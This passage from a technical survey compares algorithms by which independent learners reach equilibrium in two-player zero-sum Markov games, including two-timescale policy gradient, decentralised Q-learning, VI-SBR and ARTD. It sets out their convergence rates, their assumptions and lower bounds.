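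The second improvement doesn't depend on a simulator, and Nash-VI uses a similar one. The first is harder to carry over to online play. A player that has to reach states by playing can't complete step $h+1$ before it has good policies for the earlier steps, because those policies determine which states it visits. Li and colleagues note that online play can't follow their backward order without losing information.

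The gap still appears to be open. Chen and colleagues describe V-learning's dependence on the horizon as suboptimal in a monograph dated November 2026. The same month, Liu and colleagues published an algorithm for a learner who can't see the opponent's actions, but it has a bound on regret, the reward lost during play, rather than on the number of episodes needed to output an equilibrium. If both players had low regret of this kind, some state-by-state mixture of their past policies would be close to equilibrium, but neither player could identify that mixture from the regret bound.

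## Do independent policy gradient and Q-learning reach an equilibrium?

V-learning's players finish with a mixture of past policies, which requires storing a vast record. Practitioners usually take the simpler approach of training each player with a standard single-agent method, such as policy gradient or Q-learning, and keeping the final policy. This can fail badly, as it did in Littman's soccer game, where both Q-learners lost every game to a trained challenger. Theorists have since proved that modified versions of both methods approach equilibrium in zero-sum games. These versions require one player's whole policy to change slowly in policy gradient, and both players' value estimates to change slowly in Q-learning.

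### Policy gradient with a slow player and a fast player

Daskalakis and colleagues study games in which play stops after each step with probability at least $\zeta>0$. The first state is drawn from a distribution $\rho$, and rewards lie between $-1$ and 1. Each player fixes a Markov policy before each episode and observes only the states, its own actions and the rewards during it.

The min-player stores a table $x$ with one probability $x_{s,a}$ for each state and action, and the max-player stores a similar table $y$. Both use *ε-greedy exploration*, which means that they play at random a small share of the time. If the min-player's share is $\kappa_x$ and it has $B$ actions, it takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

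$$\pi_x(a\mid s)=(1-\kappa_x)\,x_{s,a}+\kappa_x/B .$$

After an episode with total reward $R$, the players update their tables with the REINFORCE rule, which Ronald Williams published in 1992:

$$x\leftarrow \operatorname{Proj}\Big(x-\eta_x R\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_x(a_t\mid s_t)\Big),\qquad y\leftarrow \operatorname{Proj}\Big(y+\eta_y R\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_y(b_t\mid s_t)\Big).$$

Here $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the min-player's and max-player's actions, and $\operatorname{Proj}$ moves the result to the nearest table of valid probabilities.

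The min-player can apply this rule without knowing the opponent's policy or the transition probabilities. The probability of an episode is the product of both players' action probabilities and the transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum in which only the min-player's terms depend on $x$. The slope of that sum in $x$ therefore involves only the min-player's own action probabilities, and multiplying it by $R$ gives an estimate of the slope of the expected reward that is correct on average.

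The estimate is noisy because the slope of $\log\pi$ is about $1/\pi$ for the action taken, which is large when that action is unlikely. Exploration limits this noise. With ten actions and $\kappa_x=0.01$, it gives every action a probability of at least 0.001, so no single action can contribute more than about 1,000 times the reward.

### What the theorem guarantees

If both players learn at the same speed, they can spiral away from equilibrium, as they do in matching pennies. Daskalakis and colleagues prevent this with a *two-timescale* rule. For a target accuracy $\varepsilon$, they set the step sizes to about $\eta_x\approx\varepsilon^{10.5}$ and $\eta_y\approx\varepsilon^{6}$, with exploration shares of about $\kappa_x\approx\varepsilon$ and $\kappa_y\approx\varepsilon^2$. After $N$ episodes, the min-player's policies satisfy

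$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(V_\rho^{\dagger,x^{(i)}}-V_\rho^\star\big)\Big]\le\varepsilon .$$

The number of episodes is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $S$, $A$, $B$, $1/\zeta$ and a *mismatch coefficient*, explained below.

This bounds the slow player's average exploitability over training, so a policy picked at random from its training history has low expected exploitability. At most a tenth of its policies can have an exploitability above $10\varepsilon$, but its final policy could be one of them. However, each policy is an ordinary Markov policy, and neither player has to store more than its current table.

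For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and ignoring constants, the slow player's step size is $3\times10^{-11}$, about 30,000 times smaller than the fast player's. Moving one probability by 0.1 would then take about three billion episodes, even if the slope stayed at 1. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise the powers of $\varepsilon$ in the step sizes and expect that they can be improved.

Matching pennies shows why the different speeds help and why only the slow player gets a guarantee. If the min-player plays heads with probability $\tfrac12+x$ and the max-player with probability $\tfrac12+y$, the expected reward is again $\tfrac12+2xy$. A max-player that learns much faster nearly reaches a best response before the min-player's strategy changes noticeably. That best response is always heads when $x>0$ and always tails when $x<0$, and it earns $\tfrac12+|x|$. The min-player is therefore approximately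 minimising $\tfrac12+|x|$, which is lowest at its equilibrium strategy, $x=0$. The max-player swings between always heads and always tails, both of which are easy to beat. Getting a good policy for each player takes two training runs, with the learning speeds swapped in the second.

The proof for general games follows the same steps. Let $\Phi(x)$ be what a best-responding max-player earns against $x$. The slow player approximately minimises $\Phi$. Because $\Phi$ has kinks where its slope is undefined, such as the one at the bottom of the valley, the proof measures progress on a smoothed version of $\Phi$.

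### When does a flat slope mean a good policy?

This argument needs the fast player to find a best response by climbing. That isn't obvious, since the value of a Markov game is not concave in a player's policy and a climber might get stuck. Daskalakis and colleagues rule this out with a property called *gradient dominance*. For a fixed opponent, it limits what a player could gain by switching to a best response:

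$$\text{possible gain}\;\le\;C\Big(\frac{1}{\zeta}\,G+\frac{2\kappa}{\zeta^3}\Big).$$

$G$ is the largest gain from moving to any other table, as estimated from the current slope, and $\kappa$ is the player's exploration share. When the slope is zero, $G$ is zero, so the policy is nearly a best response if $C$ is not too large.

$C$ depends on where games start. Let $d^{\mu,\nu}_\rho(s)$ be the share of time that play spends in state $s$ under the policies $\mu$ and $\nu$. The mismatch coefficient is the worst value of $C$ for either player:

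$$C_{\mathcal G}=\max\Big\{\max_{\nu}\min_{\mu\in \mathrm{BR}(\nu)}\max_s\frac{d_\rho^{\mu,\nu}(s)}{\rho(s)},\;\;\max_{\mu}\min_{\nu\in \mathrm{BR}(\mu)}\max_s\frac{d_\rho^{\mu,\nu}(s)}{\rho(s)}\Big\},$$

where $\mathrm{BR}$ stands for the set of best responses. The coefficient is large if a best response spends much of its time in states where games rarely start.

Without exploration, policy gradient can get stuck even when the opponent has no influence. Suppose that in the first state, action 1 leads to a state $G_1$ and action 2 ends the game with reward 0. In $G_1$, action 1 gives the max-player a reward of 1 and action 2 gives 0. If the player takes action 1 with probability $p_1$ in the first state and $p_2$ in $G_1$, its expected reward is $p_1p_2$. Both partial derivatives are zero at $p_1=p_2=0$, so a player that starts there without exploration stays there, although it could get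 a reward of 1. The mismatch coefficient is infinite because games never start in $G_1$ but the best policy goes there.

Now let one game in ten start in $G_1$. The player earns $0.9\,p_1p_2+0.1\,p_2$, whose slope in $p_2$ is 0.1 even when both probabilities are zero. The player raises $p_2$, which makes the slope in $p_1$ positive, so it then raises $p_1$ too. The best policy spends about half its time in $G_1$, so the mismatch coefficient is about 5.

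Exploration doesn't replace these varied starts. Suppose a player must choose correctly in ten such states in a row to reach a reward, with two actions in each, and has settled on the wrong action in all of them. If it picks a uniformly random action with probability 0.1, it reaches the reward about once in $10^{13}$ games.

In Go, where every game starts from an empty board, the mismatch coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. A designer with a simulator could start games from random positions instead. If all $S$ positions are equally likely starting points, the coefficient is at most $S$, which is acceptable for a game with thousands of states but too large to be useful for Go. Some other analyses require the ratio to be bounded for every pair of policies, which is harder to satisfy. Daskalakis and colleagues construct a game with five states where that condition fails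 but the mismatch coefficient is finite.

The method also falls short of strong independence because the players must agree on who learns slowly. Without that agreement, both might choose the slow rate or both the fast one, and they would then learn at equal speeds. A real competitor would also have reason to avoid the fast role, since it comes with no guarantee.

### Faster policy gradient

*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis et al., 2025) speeds up learning by removing the fast player's sudden swings. Its first algorithm subtracts from the fast player's reward a small penalty that grows when the player concentrates on a few states and actions. In matching pennies with a penalty weight of $m$, the best response becomes $y=x/m$, capped at $\pm\tfrac12$. With $m=0.1$ and $x=0.01$, the fast player shows heads with probability 0.6 instead of 1. Because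 the best response changes gradually, the slow player can take larger steps.

In the first algorithm, the fast player makes many updates for each update by the slow player. In the second, the players take turns making one update each, but with unequal step sizes. The first needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-5.5}$ updates and the second $\varepsilon^{-6}$, and each update uses a batch of episodes that also grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The guarantee covers the best pair of policies from the run, so the players still have to identify that pair. Every state must have a positive probability of being the starting state. The bounds grow with the reciprocal of the smallest of these probabilities, and this reciprocal is at least $S$, the number of states.

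Kalogiannis and colleagues gave both players the same step size of 0.1 in experiments on a repeated rock-paper-scissors game with a useless fourth action. Exploitability still fell to a small positive level. A smaller penalty lowered that level but slowed learning. The theorem doesn't cover equal step sizes, so the penalty and the alternation may contribute more to convergence than the proof establishes.

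### Fictitious play and best responses in Markov games

Slowing one player's learning gives the other a nearly fixed target. Game theorists found another way to do this that treats both players alike, starting from two old models of learning in matrix games. In *fictitious play*, each player plays a best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. In *best-response dynamics*, each player moves its mixed strategy steadily towards a best response to the opponent's current one. Both lead to equilibrium in zero-sum matrix games.

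In a Markov game, each state has its own matrix game, whose payoffs include the estimated values $v$ of later states, discounted by $\gamma$. These payoffs change whenever $v$ does. In 2020, David Leslie and co-authors dealt with this by changing $v$ much more slowly than the strategies, so that the players in each state have time to solve an almost fixed matrix game. Muhammed Sayin and co-authors did the same for fictitious play. According to *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026), later work extended both results to games in which the players receive the same reward, though for fictitious play only if a single player controls the transitions.

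Fictitious play needs to see the opponent's actions. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, removed this requirement.

### Decentralised Q-learning

Each player keeps an estimate $q(s,a)$ for each of its own actions and an estimate $v(s)$ for each state. On its $c$-th visit to state $s$, it does the following:

1. It plays each action with probability proportional to $\exp(q(s,a)/\tau_c)$. Call this policy $\pi$.
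2. It moves $v(s)$ towards the average of $q(s,\cdot)$ under $\pi$, with step size $\beta_c$.
3. After seeing its reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, it moves $q(s,a)$ for the action it took towards $r+\gamma v(s')$, with step size $\alpha_c/\pi(a)$, capped at 1.

The first line is a *smoothed best response*. The lower the *temperature* $\tau$, the more strongly the player favours the action with the highest estimate. If two actions have estimates of 0.51 and 0.49, the player takes the better one with probability 0.55 at $\tau=0.1$ and 0.88 at $\tau=0.01$. An exact best response would take it every time, and would switch entirely to the other action if the estimates crossed. The player updates the estimates of rare actions less often, and dividing by $\pi(a)$ in the third line compensates by making each update larger.

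The estimates $q$ change much faster than $v$, because $\beta_c/\alpha_c$ tends to zero. A player cannot see the opponent's strategy, but $q(s,\cdot)$ estimates how well each of its own actions does against that strategy, which is enough to find a best response. Since $v$ barely changes, changes in $q$ mostly reflect the opponent's play in the current state rather than changes in the value of later states. The two players settle near the equilibrium of the current matrix game, and $v(s)$ then drifts towards that game's value. This is a gradual version of Shapley's method, which solves one matrix game per state.

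Each player updates its own $v$, so the two tables need not sum to zero, and the estimated matrix game may not be zero-sum. To handle this in their proof, Sayin and colleagues construct a quantity that falls as the players learn, and use it to show that the mismatch disappears in the long run.

Both players follow the same rule with the same step sizes, so they don't have to agree on roles. Neither player needs to know that it has an opponent. If the opponent settles on a fixed policy, the learner approaches a best response to it. When both players learn, with probability 1 their value estimates converge to the equilibrium values and weighted averages of their policies in each state converge to equilibrium policies.

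The convergence is asymptotic, with no bound on how long it takes. It could take very long with the schedules in Sayin and colleagues' simulations, $\alpha_c=c^{-0.9}$ and $\beta_c=c^{-1}$. After a million visits to a state, $q$ moves only about four times as fast as $v$, and the ratio takes $10^{10}$ visits to reach ten. The theorem allows schedules that make this ratio grow faster, for example with $\alpha_c=c^{-0.6}$.

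The temperature is a greater obstacle. Exact convergence requires it to fall to zero, but slowly enough that every action keeps a reasonable probability. In the simulations that test this case, the temperature started at 0.07 and fell only to 0.066 after a million visits. Halving it would take about $10^{98}$ visits. The value estimates still came close to equilibrium in those simulations, which had five states, three actions and $\gamma=0.6$, because a temperature of 0.07 was low enough to cause little error.

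### VI-SBR: freezing the values

To bound the amount of play, *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) holds the values fixed for long stretches instead of changing them slowly. Its method, *value iteration with smoothed best response* (VI-SBR), has two nested loops.

In the inner loop, each player holds $v$ fixed for $K$ steps of play. At each step, it moves its policy in every state slightly towards the smoothed best response to $q$, plays an action, and updates $q$ for that action using the observed reward and next state. The policy changes more slowly than $q$, by a constant factor, so that $q$ can track the opponent's changing play. In the outer loop, each player replaces $v(s)$ with the average of $q(s,\cdot)$ under its current policy, and the inner loop restarts from the current tables.

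Each outer round imitates one round of Shapley's method, which multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.9$, it takes 22 rounds to reduce the error by a factor of ten, if the inner loops are accurate enough. Chen and colleagues also prove that the sum of the two players' value tables shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ per round, apart from the error in $q$. The analysis of decentralised Q-learning showed only that this mismatch eventually vanishes, without giving a rate.

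With smoothing, the players converge to the equilibrium of a game with a reward for randomising, which differs from the real equilibrium by an amount that grows with the temperature $\tau$. A low temperature reduces this bias, but the players then rarely try actions that currently look bad and so learn little about them. With ten actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\tau=0.1$, the proof only guarantees that a player takes each action with probability at least about $10^{-88}$. The resulting bound on the number of samples is exponential in $1/\varepsilon$.

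The first version of the paper stopped there. The extended version makes the players act completely at random with probability $\tau$, which raises the guaranteed probability in the example to 0.01. VI-SBR then reaches an expected duality gap of $\varepsilon$ after about $\varepsilon^{-8}$ steps of play, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee holds for the players' final policies, without averaging over past ones.

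Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies this number by 256, and the constants are large too. One term in the bound is of order $m\tau/(1-\gamma)^3$, where $m$ is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions. In the example, $\tau$ must fall to $10^{-5}$ to reduce this term to 0.1.

Two papers from 2026 build on these ideas. In the method of Donmez and colleagues, each player updates $q$ fastest, the policy more slowly and $v$ slowest. Players respond greedily and explore at a fixed rate, and their current policies come close to equilibrium as play continues. The remaining gain from deviating is at most $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)^2$ for rewards between $-1$ and 1, where $\kappa$ is the exploration share. With $\gamma=0.9$ and 1% exploration, this is 2, a tenth of the range of possible values. The same rule also converges when the players share a common reward, but neither result gives a rate. *Fast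 Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) reduces the amount of play needed to about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ by separating the averaging of noisy samples from the slow changes to $v$.

### Could the assumptions hold in a large game?

Unlike V-learning, which explores using optimistic estimates, none of these methods explores deliberately. Each proof therefore assumes that the game's transitions take the players to every state.

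| Method | Players' roles | What the guarantee covers | Amount of play | Condition on the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-timescale policy gradient | One slow, one fast | The slow player's policies, on average | Polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ | Games often start in the states that best responses visit |
| Policy gradient with a penalty | One slow, one fast | The best pair of policies | $\varepsilon^{-5.5}$ or $\varepsilon^{-6}$ updates, each with a batch of episodes | Games start in every state |
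| Decentralised Q-learning | Same | Value estimates and averaged policies | No bound | Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other; for exact convergence, every sequence must |
| Actor-dual-critic | Same | Current policies, up to an exploration error | No bound | Any state can follow any other in a single step |
| VI-SBR with exploration | Same | Final policies | $\varepsilon^{-8}$ steps | Under any two deterministic policies, play keeps returning to every state, without a fixed rhythm |

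Suppose two programs play one game of Go after another, and we treat the whole sequence as one long game. The weakest condition in the table then holds, because some sequence of moves leads to each position that can occur. The stronger conditions fail. Two deterministic players would repeat the same game forever and never reach any other position, which violates VI-SBR's condition. That condition fails in any game where one player can avoid some state forever.

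A designer could repair this by making play jump to a random state with a small probability $p$ after each step. The jumps do not depend on the players' actions, so they change the incentives only by lowering the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $(1-p)\gamma$. Every condition in the table then holds. But with $p=0.01$ and 10,000 states, the jumps alone reach each state only once in a million steps on average, and in a game with as many positions as Go they would almost never reach the same one twice. Zhang's method has the same problem, since it assumes a bound $L$ on the expected time to reach any state from any other, and $L$ can't be smaller than $S-1$.

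The repair also requires a simulator that can start from any state. A designer who has such a simulator and controls both players can instead use Q-FTRL, which needs a number of samples proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2}$ and makes no assumption about which states play will reach.

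## Do the policies that independent learners play settle down?

VI-SBR brings the players' final policies close to equilibrium after about $\varepsilon^{-8}$ steps of play. V-learning needs only about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ episodes, but its guarantee covers a mixture of past policies, and the policies its players use during learning may be poor.

The slower guarantee can still be worth having. Tables of probabilities are easy to average, but large programs store their policies in neural networks, and Fiegel and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to average those. Play may also have consequences while the players are still learning. If a security agency's patrols cycle through predictable patterns, an attacker can exploit each day's pattern, even if the patrols are well balanced over the year.

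### The last round and every round

In a matrix game, players can guarantee good final strategies with a trivial method described in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025). They run any no-regret algorithm for $T-1$ rounds and play their average strategies in round $T$. But every earlier pair of strategies could be as easy to beat as those in the four-round cycle of matching pennies. A useful theorem therefore bounds the duality gap in every round and doesn't require the players to know $T$ in advance.

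Cai, Luo and colleagues turn the trick into a method that has such a guarantee. Each player runs a no-regret algorithm privately but plays the running average of its strategies in every round. The algorithm needs to know how each action would have done against the opponent's private strategy $y_t$, whereas the player faces the opponent's average $\bar y_t$. Because rewards are linear in the opponent's strategy, the player can work out what it needs:

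$$M y_t = t\,M\bar y_t-(t-1)\,M\bar y_{t-1}.$$

If the players see the expected payoff of every action, the gap of the strategies they play falls like $\log d/t$, where $d$ is the number of actions per player. If they see only their own sampled rewards, the subtraction in the recovery step multiplies the noise by about $t$, so they need many samples for each estimate and the rate slows to $t^{-1/5}$. The recovery step fails for whole policies in a Markov game because values aren't linear in the policies.

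### Turning the spiral inwards

Other methods change the learning rule itself. In the game with reward $xy$, players who take simultaneous gradient steps spiral away from equilibrium. An *optimistic* gradient step counts the newest slope twice and subtracts the previous one:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,(2y_t-y_{t-1}),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta\,(2x_t-x_{t-1}).$$

In effect, each player guesses that the opponent will move next time as it moved last time. With $\eta=0.1$, the players still circle the equilibrium about once every 62 rounds, but each lap brings them 27% closer to it. After 1,000 rounds, their distance from it is about 1/160 of what it was at the start.

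*Regularisation* also turns the spiral inwards, by giving each player a small penalty, with weight $\tau$, for moving away from a central strategy. In the same game the max-player's step becomes $x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta(y_t-\tau x_t)$, and each round multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by $(1-\eta\tau)^2+\eta^2$. This is less than 1 if $\tau$ is more than about $\eta/2$. But in most games the penalty shifts the equilibrium by an amount that grows with $\tau$, so the players must lower $\tau$ as they learn.

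A rough calculation shows how fast the players can lower $\tau$ when their rewards are noisy. Each round reduces the squared distance from the shifted equilibrium by a fraction of about $\eta\tau$ and adds noise of about $\eta^2$, so the two effects balance when the squared distance is about $\eta/\tau$. To keep the distance below $\tau$, the size of the shift, the players need $\eta$ to be at most about $\tau^3$, which makes the fraction about $\tau^4$. If this fraction fell faster than $1/t$, the reductions would add up to too little for the players to reach the equilibrium. So $\tau$ can fall no faster than about $t^{-1/4}$, and the gap falls at the same rate.

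This calculation assumes noise of limited size, which is a problem for players who see only their own rewards. A player that takes an action with probability $p$ and loses $\ell$ records a loss of $\ell/p$, which is very large when $p$ is small. With the usual entropy-based penalty, which leads to exponential weights, a single update can add noise of order $\ell^2/p$, or 1,000 for $p=0.001$ and $\ell=1$. Because the player rarely takes that action, the noise is moderate on average, but not in every update.

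Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, replace entropy with the *log-barrier* $-\sum_i\log p_i$, which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. An update then adds noise of order $\ell^2$, which is at most 1. Suppose a player takes an action with probability 0.01 and loses 1. With a step size of 0.1, exponential weights divide that action's weight by about 22,000, so the player practically never tries it again. The log-barrier update lowers the probability from 0.01 to about 0.009.

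Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues prove that if $\tau$ is of order $t^{-1/4}$ and $\eta$ is of order $t^{-3/4}$, as in the rough calculation, the gap is of order $t^{-1/4}$ in every round, with high probability. The players share nothing and don't need to know how long they will play. Earlier methods had reached this rate only near a fixed final round or with a shared random number.

### From matrix games to Markov games

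In a Markov game, the players face a matrix game in each state, and its payoffs depend on the estimated values of later states. The players' targets therefore change whenever those estimates do.

Chen-Yu Wei and co-authors dealt with this in 2021 by combining optimistic gradient steps in each state with a value estimate that changes slowly. Their bound on the gap falls like $t^{-1/8}$ over $t$ steps of play. But as Cai and colleagues explain, the players must keep their policies fixed for a block of rounds to measure the gradients accurately, then update every state at once. They must also know in advance how long play can take to reach a state, because the block's length depends on it.

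Cai and colleagues' 2023 algorithm removes both requirements. Each player runs exponential weights with an entropy penalty in every state, and updates only the state it is in. It learns from the immediate loss plus the discounted value estimate of the next state. On the $n$-th visit to a state, the player moves its value estimate for that state towards the new sample with a step size close to $1/n$. The gap falls like $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ for any fixed $\nu>0$, and the bound holds in every round of a single run.

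A smaller $\nu$ slightly improves the rate but greatly increases the factor $L^{2+1/\nu}$ in the bound, where $L$ is an upper bound on the expected time to reach any state. If $L=100$, $\nu=1$ gives a rate of $t^{-1/10}$ and a factor of $10^6$, while $\nu=0.1$ gives a rate of $t^{-1/9.1}$ and a factor of $10^{24}$.

| Method | Policies covered | Gap after $t$ steps | Must know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
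| Wei and co-authors | Final | $t^{-1/8}$ | Length of training and a bound on $L$ |
| VI-SBR | Final, in expectation | $t^{-1/8}$ | Length of training |
| Cai and colleagues | Every round | $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ | Neither |
| ARTD | Every round | $t^{-1/4}$ | Neither |

The last method in the table, Adaptive Regularised TD Learning (ARTD), dates from October 2026. Its author, Zhang, attributes the slowness of the 2023 algorithm to its use of one value estimate for two purposes. The estimate averages out the noise in the samples, which works best if it can follow them quickly, and it sets the payoffs that the policies learn from, which should change slowly. ARTD keeps a separate estimate for each purpose.

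### Splitting the duality gap

ARTD's design starts from an inequality that divides the duality gap into two errors. Let $w(s)$, between 0 and 1, estimate $(1-\gamma)V^\star(s)$, the value of state $s$ rescaled by the discount factor. With $w$ standing in for the future, the players in state $s$ face a *local* matrix game with payoffs

$$M_s(w)_{ab}=(1-\gamma)\,r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,w(s').$$

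Write $\Delta(x,y;w)$ for the largest duality gap of the players' current mixes in any of these local games. Write $(\mathcal Tw)(s)$ for the value of the local game in $s$. If $w$ were exactly right, $\mathcal Tw$ would equal $w$, so the largest difference between them, $\|\mathcal Tw-w\|_\infty$, measures how inconsistent the estimates are. It is called the *Bellman error*. Then

$$\operatorname{Gap}(x,y)\;\le\;\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\Delta(x,y;w)+\|\mathcal Tw-w\|_\infty\Big),$$

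where $\operatorname{Gap}$ is the duality gap from the worst starting state.

To see why, we can fix the min-player's policy $y$ and let the max-player best-respond. In any state, the max-player gains at most $\Delta$ in one step over the value of the local game, which is at most the Bellman error above $w(s)$. The max-player can gain this much again at every later step, discounted by $\gamma$ each time, so the total is at most the sum of the two errors divided by $1-\gamma$. Undoing the rescaling divides by $1-\gamma$ once more, and adding the same bound for the min-player gives the factor of 2. With $\gamma=0.9$ the multiplier is 200, so two errors of 0.0005 each allow a gap of 0.2 when values range from 0 to 10.

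### How ARTD works

The policies have to reduce the local gaps while the value estimates reduce the Bellman error. ARTD divides play into *covers*, each of which ends once the players have taken at least one step from every state. During a cover, $w$ and the regularisation weight $\tau$ stay fixed. In each round, each player does the following in the current state $s$:

1. It draws an action from its policy, observes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and computes the target $Y=(1-\gamma)r+\gamma w(s')$.
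2. It updates its policy in $s$ with a log-barrier step. The max-player treats $Y-w(s)$ as a gain and the min-player treats it as a loss. No probability may fall below a small floor.
3. It moves a running average $z(s)$ towards $Y$.

At the end of the cover, each player makes two more updates:

4. It moves $w$ towards $z$ with a small step size $\beta$, after clipping every difference to the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$: $w\leftarrow w+\beta\operatorname{clip}(z-w,-\tau,\tau)$.
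5. It lowers $\tau$ by a small percentage. The percentage shrinks if $z$ and $w$ differ by more than $\tau$ in some state.

When $\tau$ is small, the running average $z$ moves at a rate of order $\tau^2$, the policies at order $\tau^3$ and $w$ at order $\tau^4$. If $\tau=0.01$, these rates are $10^{-4}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-8}$, ignoring constants. So $z$ can average its noisy samples before the policies change much, and the policies can adapt to their local games before $w$ changes those games. Clipping prevents even a very wrong value estimate from moving suddenly, but it also slows the correction of large errors, so step 5 delays changes in $\tau$ until the value estimates catch up.

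Both errors in the inequality stay roughly proportional to $\tau$. Each cover lowers $\tau$ by a fraction of order $\tau^4$, so reaching a given $\tau$ takes about $\tau^{-4}$ covers. Up to logarithmic factors, a cover lasts at most about $L+1$ rounds. The gap after $t$ rounds is therefore of order $t^{-1/4}$, and the players need about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rounds to reduce it to $\varepsilon$. With high probability, the bound holds for all rounds simultaneously.

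With the game's other parameters included, but without constants and logarithms, the number of rounds that the players need is at most

$$\frac{(A+B)^4\,(L+1)}{(1-\gamma)^9\,\varepsilon^4}.$$

For ten actions per player, $\gamma=0.9$ and $L=10{,}000$, the formula gives about $1.6\times10^{18}$ rounds to reach a gap of 1, a tenth of the largest possible value. This is far fewer rounds than the 2023 bound gives but still far more than anyone could run, although real runs may need many fewer.

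The players never communicate, but their tables $z$ and $w$ stay identical because both start from the same numbers and each player can recover the other's reward by negating its own. The local games are therefore exactly zero-sum, unlike those in decentralised Q-learning and VI-SBR. ARTD requires each player to know how many actions the opponent has. If the opponent doesn't run ARTD but settles on a fixed policy, the learner's policy approaches a best response to it.

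### The hitting-time assumption

The results of Wei, Cai and Zhang all rely on a *uniform hitting-time assumption*: a single finite $L$ bounds the expected time to get from any state to any other, under every pair of policies that depend only on the current state. Players therefore can't avoid a state for long even if they try, so the methods don't need deliberate exploration.

The assumption excludes even some very simple games. If the players restart the two-step game after every episode and both always take action 1, they never reach state $Y$, so no finite $L$ exists. Adding a 1% chance per step of a jump to a random state would make $L$ at most 300, because the game has three states. In ARTD's bound, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to $L$.

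Cai and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs no such assumption. It adds an exploration bonus like V-learning's and guarantees what they call *path convergence*. In each round, they measure how much the players could gain by deviating for one step in their current state, if both played an equilibrium afterwards. The average of this gain falls like $t^{-1/10}$, so the players' average reward during training approaches the value of the game. But a player's policy could remain poor in states that play rarely reaches, and an opponent could exploit it by steering play there.

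### Why hidden actions slow the players down

For independent learners, $t^{-1/4}$ is a natural barrier. Fiegel and colleagues proved this in 2025 with a matrix game in which the min-player chooses the row and the max-player the column. The entries are the probabilities that the max-player earns 1:

$$M^{\theta}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac23-\theta&\tfrac13+\theta\\[2pt]\tfrac13&\tfrac23\end{pmatrix}.$$

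The number $\theta$ is small, and the players don't know its sign. The max-player doesn't need to know it, because if it plays each column half the time, both rows have an expected payoff of 1/2 for any $\theta$. But the min-player's equilibrium strategy is to play the first row with probability $1/(2-6\theta)$, which is 0.588 for $\theta=0.05$ and 0.435 for $\theta=-0.05$. If the min-player can't tell the sign, its strategy has a gap of at least $|\theta|/2$ in one of the games with $\theta$ and $-\theta$.

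The min-player has to find the sign from its own rewards. Suppose the max-player plays the first column with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$. The two rows then have expected rewards of

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac{\delta}{3}-2\delta\theta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac12-\tfrac{\delta}{3}.$$

The sign of $\theta$ affects only the first row, and only through the product $\delta\theta$. With $\delta=0.1$, the first row's payoff is 0.523 if $\theta=0.05$ and 0.543 if $\theta=-0.05$. With $\delta=0$, the payoff is 0.5 either way, so the min-player cannot learn the sign of $\theta$ however long it plays. The min-player can therefore learn less as the max-player gets closer to its equilibrium.

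Telling apart two coins whose biases differ by about $\delta\theta$ takes about $1/(\delta\theta)^2$ tosses. When $\delta$ changes from round to round, the min-player therefore needs $\theta^2\sum_t\delta_t^2$ to reach some constant before it can tell them apart. But the max-player's gap is at least about $|\delta_t|/3$, so $\delta_t$ must shrink if the max-player's current strategy converges.

Suppose the root-mean-square gap falls like $t^{-a}$. Then $\delta_t^2$ is at most of order $t^{-2a}$ on average, and its sum over $T$ rounds is at most of order $T^{1-2a}$. The min-player can detect $\theta$ only if it is larger than about $T^{-(1-2a)/2}$, so its own gap may still be that large. For this to be no more than $T^{-a}$, we need

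$$a\le\frac{1-2a}{2},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad a\le\frac14 .$$

If $\delta_t=t^{-1/4}$, for example, the min-player learns about as much from a million rounds as it would from 8,000 rounds against a max-player who always picks the same column. Guarantees for average strategies don't require $\delta_t$ to shrink, so the averages can reach a rate of $t^{-1/2}$.

The theorem rules out a root-mean-square gap below $t^{-1/4}/236$. Because the constant is small, this bound exceeds $t^{-1/2}$ only after about three billion rounds, so the proof doesn't show a noticeable slowdown in shorter runs.

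The best possible rate also depends on how one averages the gap over runs. Suppose the players explore in a share $q$ of rounds and otherwise play the best strategies they have found. After $t$ rounds, those strategies have a gap of about $1/\sqrt{qt}$, while the gap in an exploring round can be 1. The expected gap is about $q+1/\sqrt{qt}$, which reaches its minimum, of order $t^{-1/3}$, at $q\approx t^{-1/3}$. Squaring the gaps gives the rare bad rounds more weight. The mean square is about $q+1/(qt)$, which is smallest at $q\approx t^{-1/2}$, and its root is then of order $t^{-1/4}$. Fiegel and colleagues prove that both rates are the best possible, up to logarithmic factors. Their exploring method needs one shared random number, so that both players explore in the same rounds.

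### When the players see each other's actions

In the same $2\times2$ game, a min-player who sees the max-player's choices can use just the rounds in which both players took their first action. The probability of a reward in those rounds is $\tfrac23-\theta$, with no factor of $\delta$. Such rounds occur about a quarter of the time near equilibrium, so the min-player can find the sign of $\theta$ in about $1/\theta^2$ rounds, and the $t^{-1/4}$ limit no longer applies.

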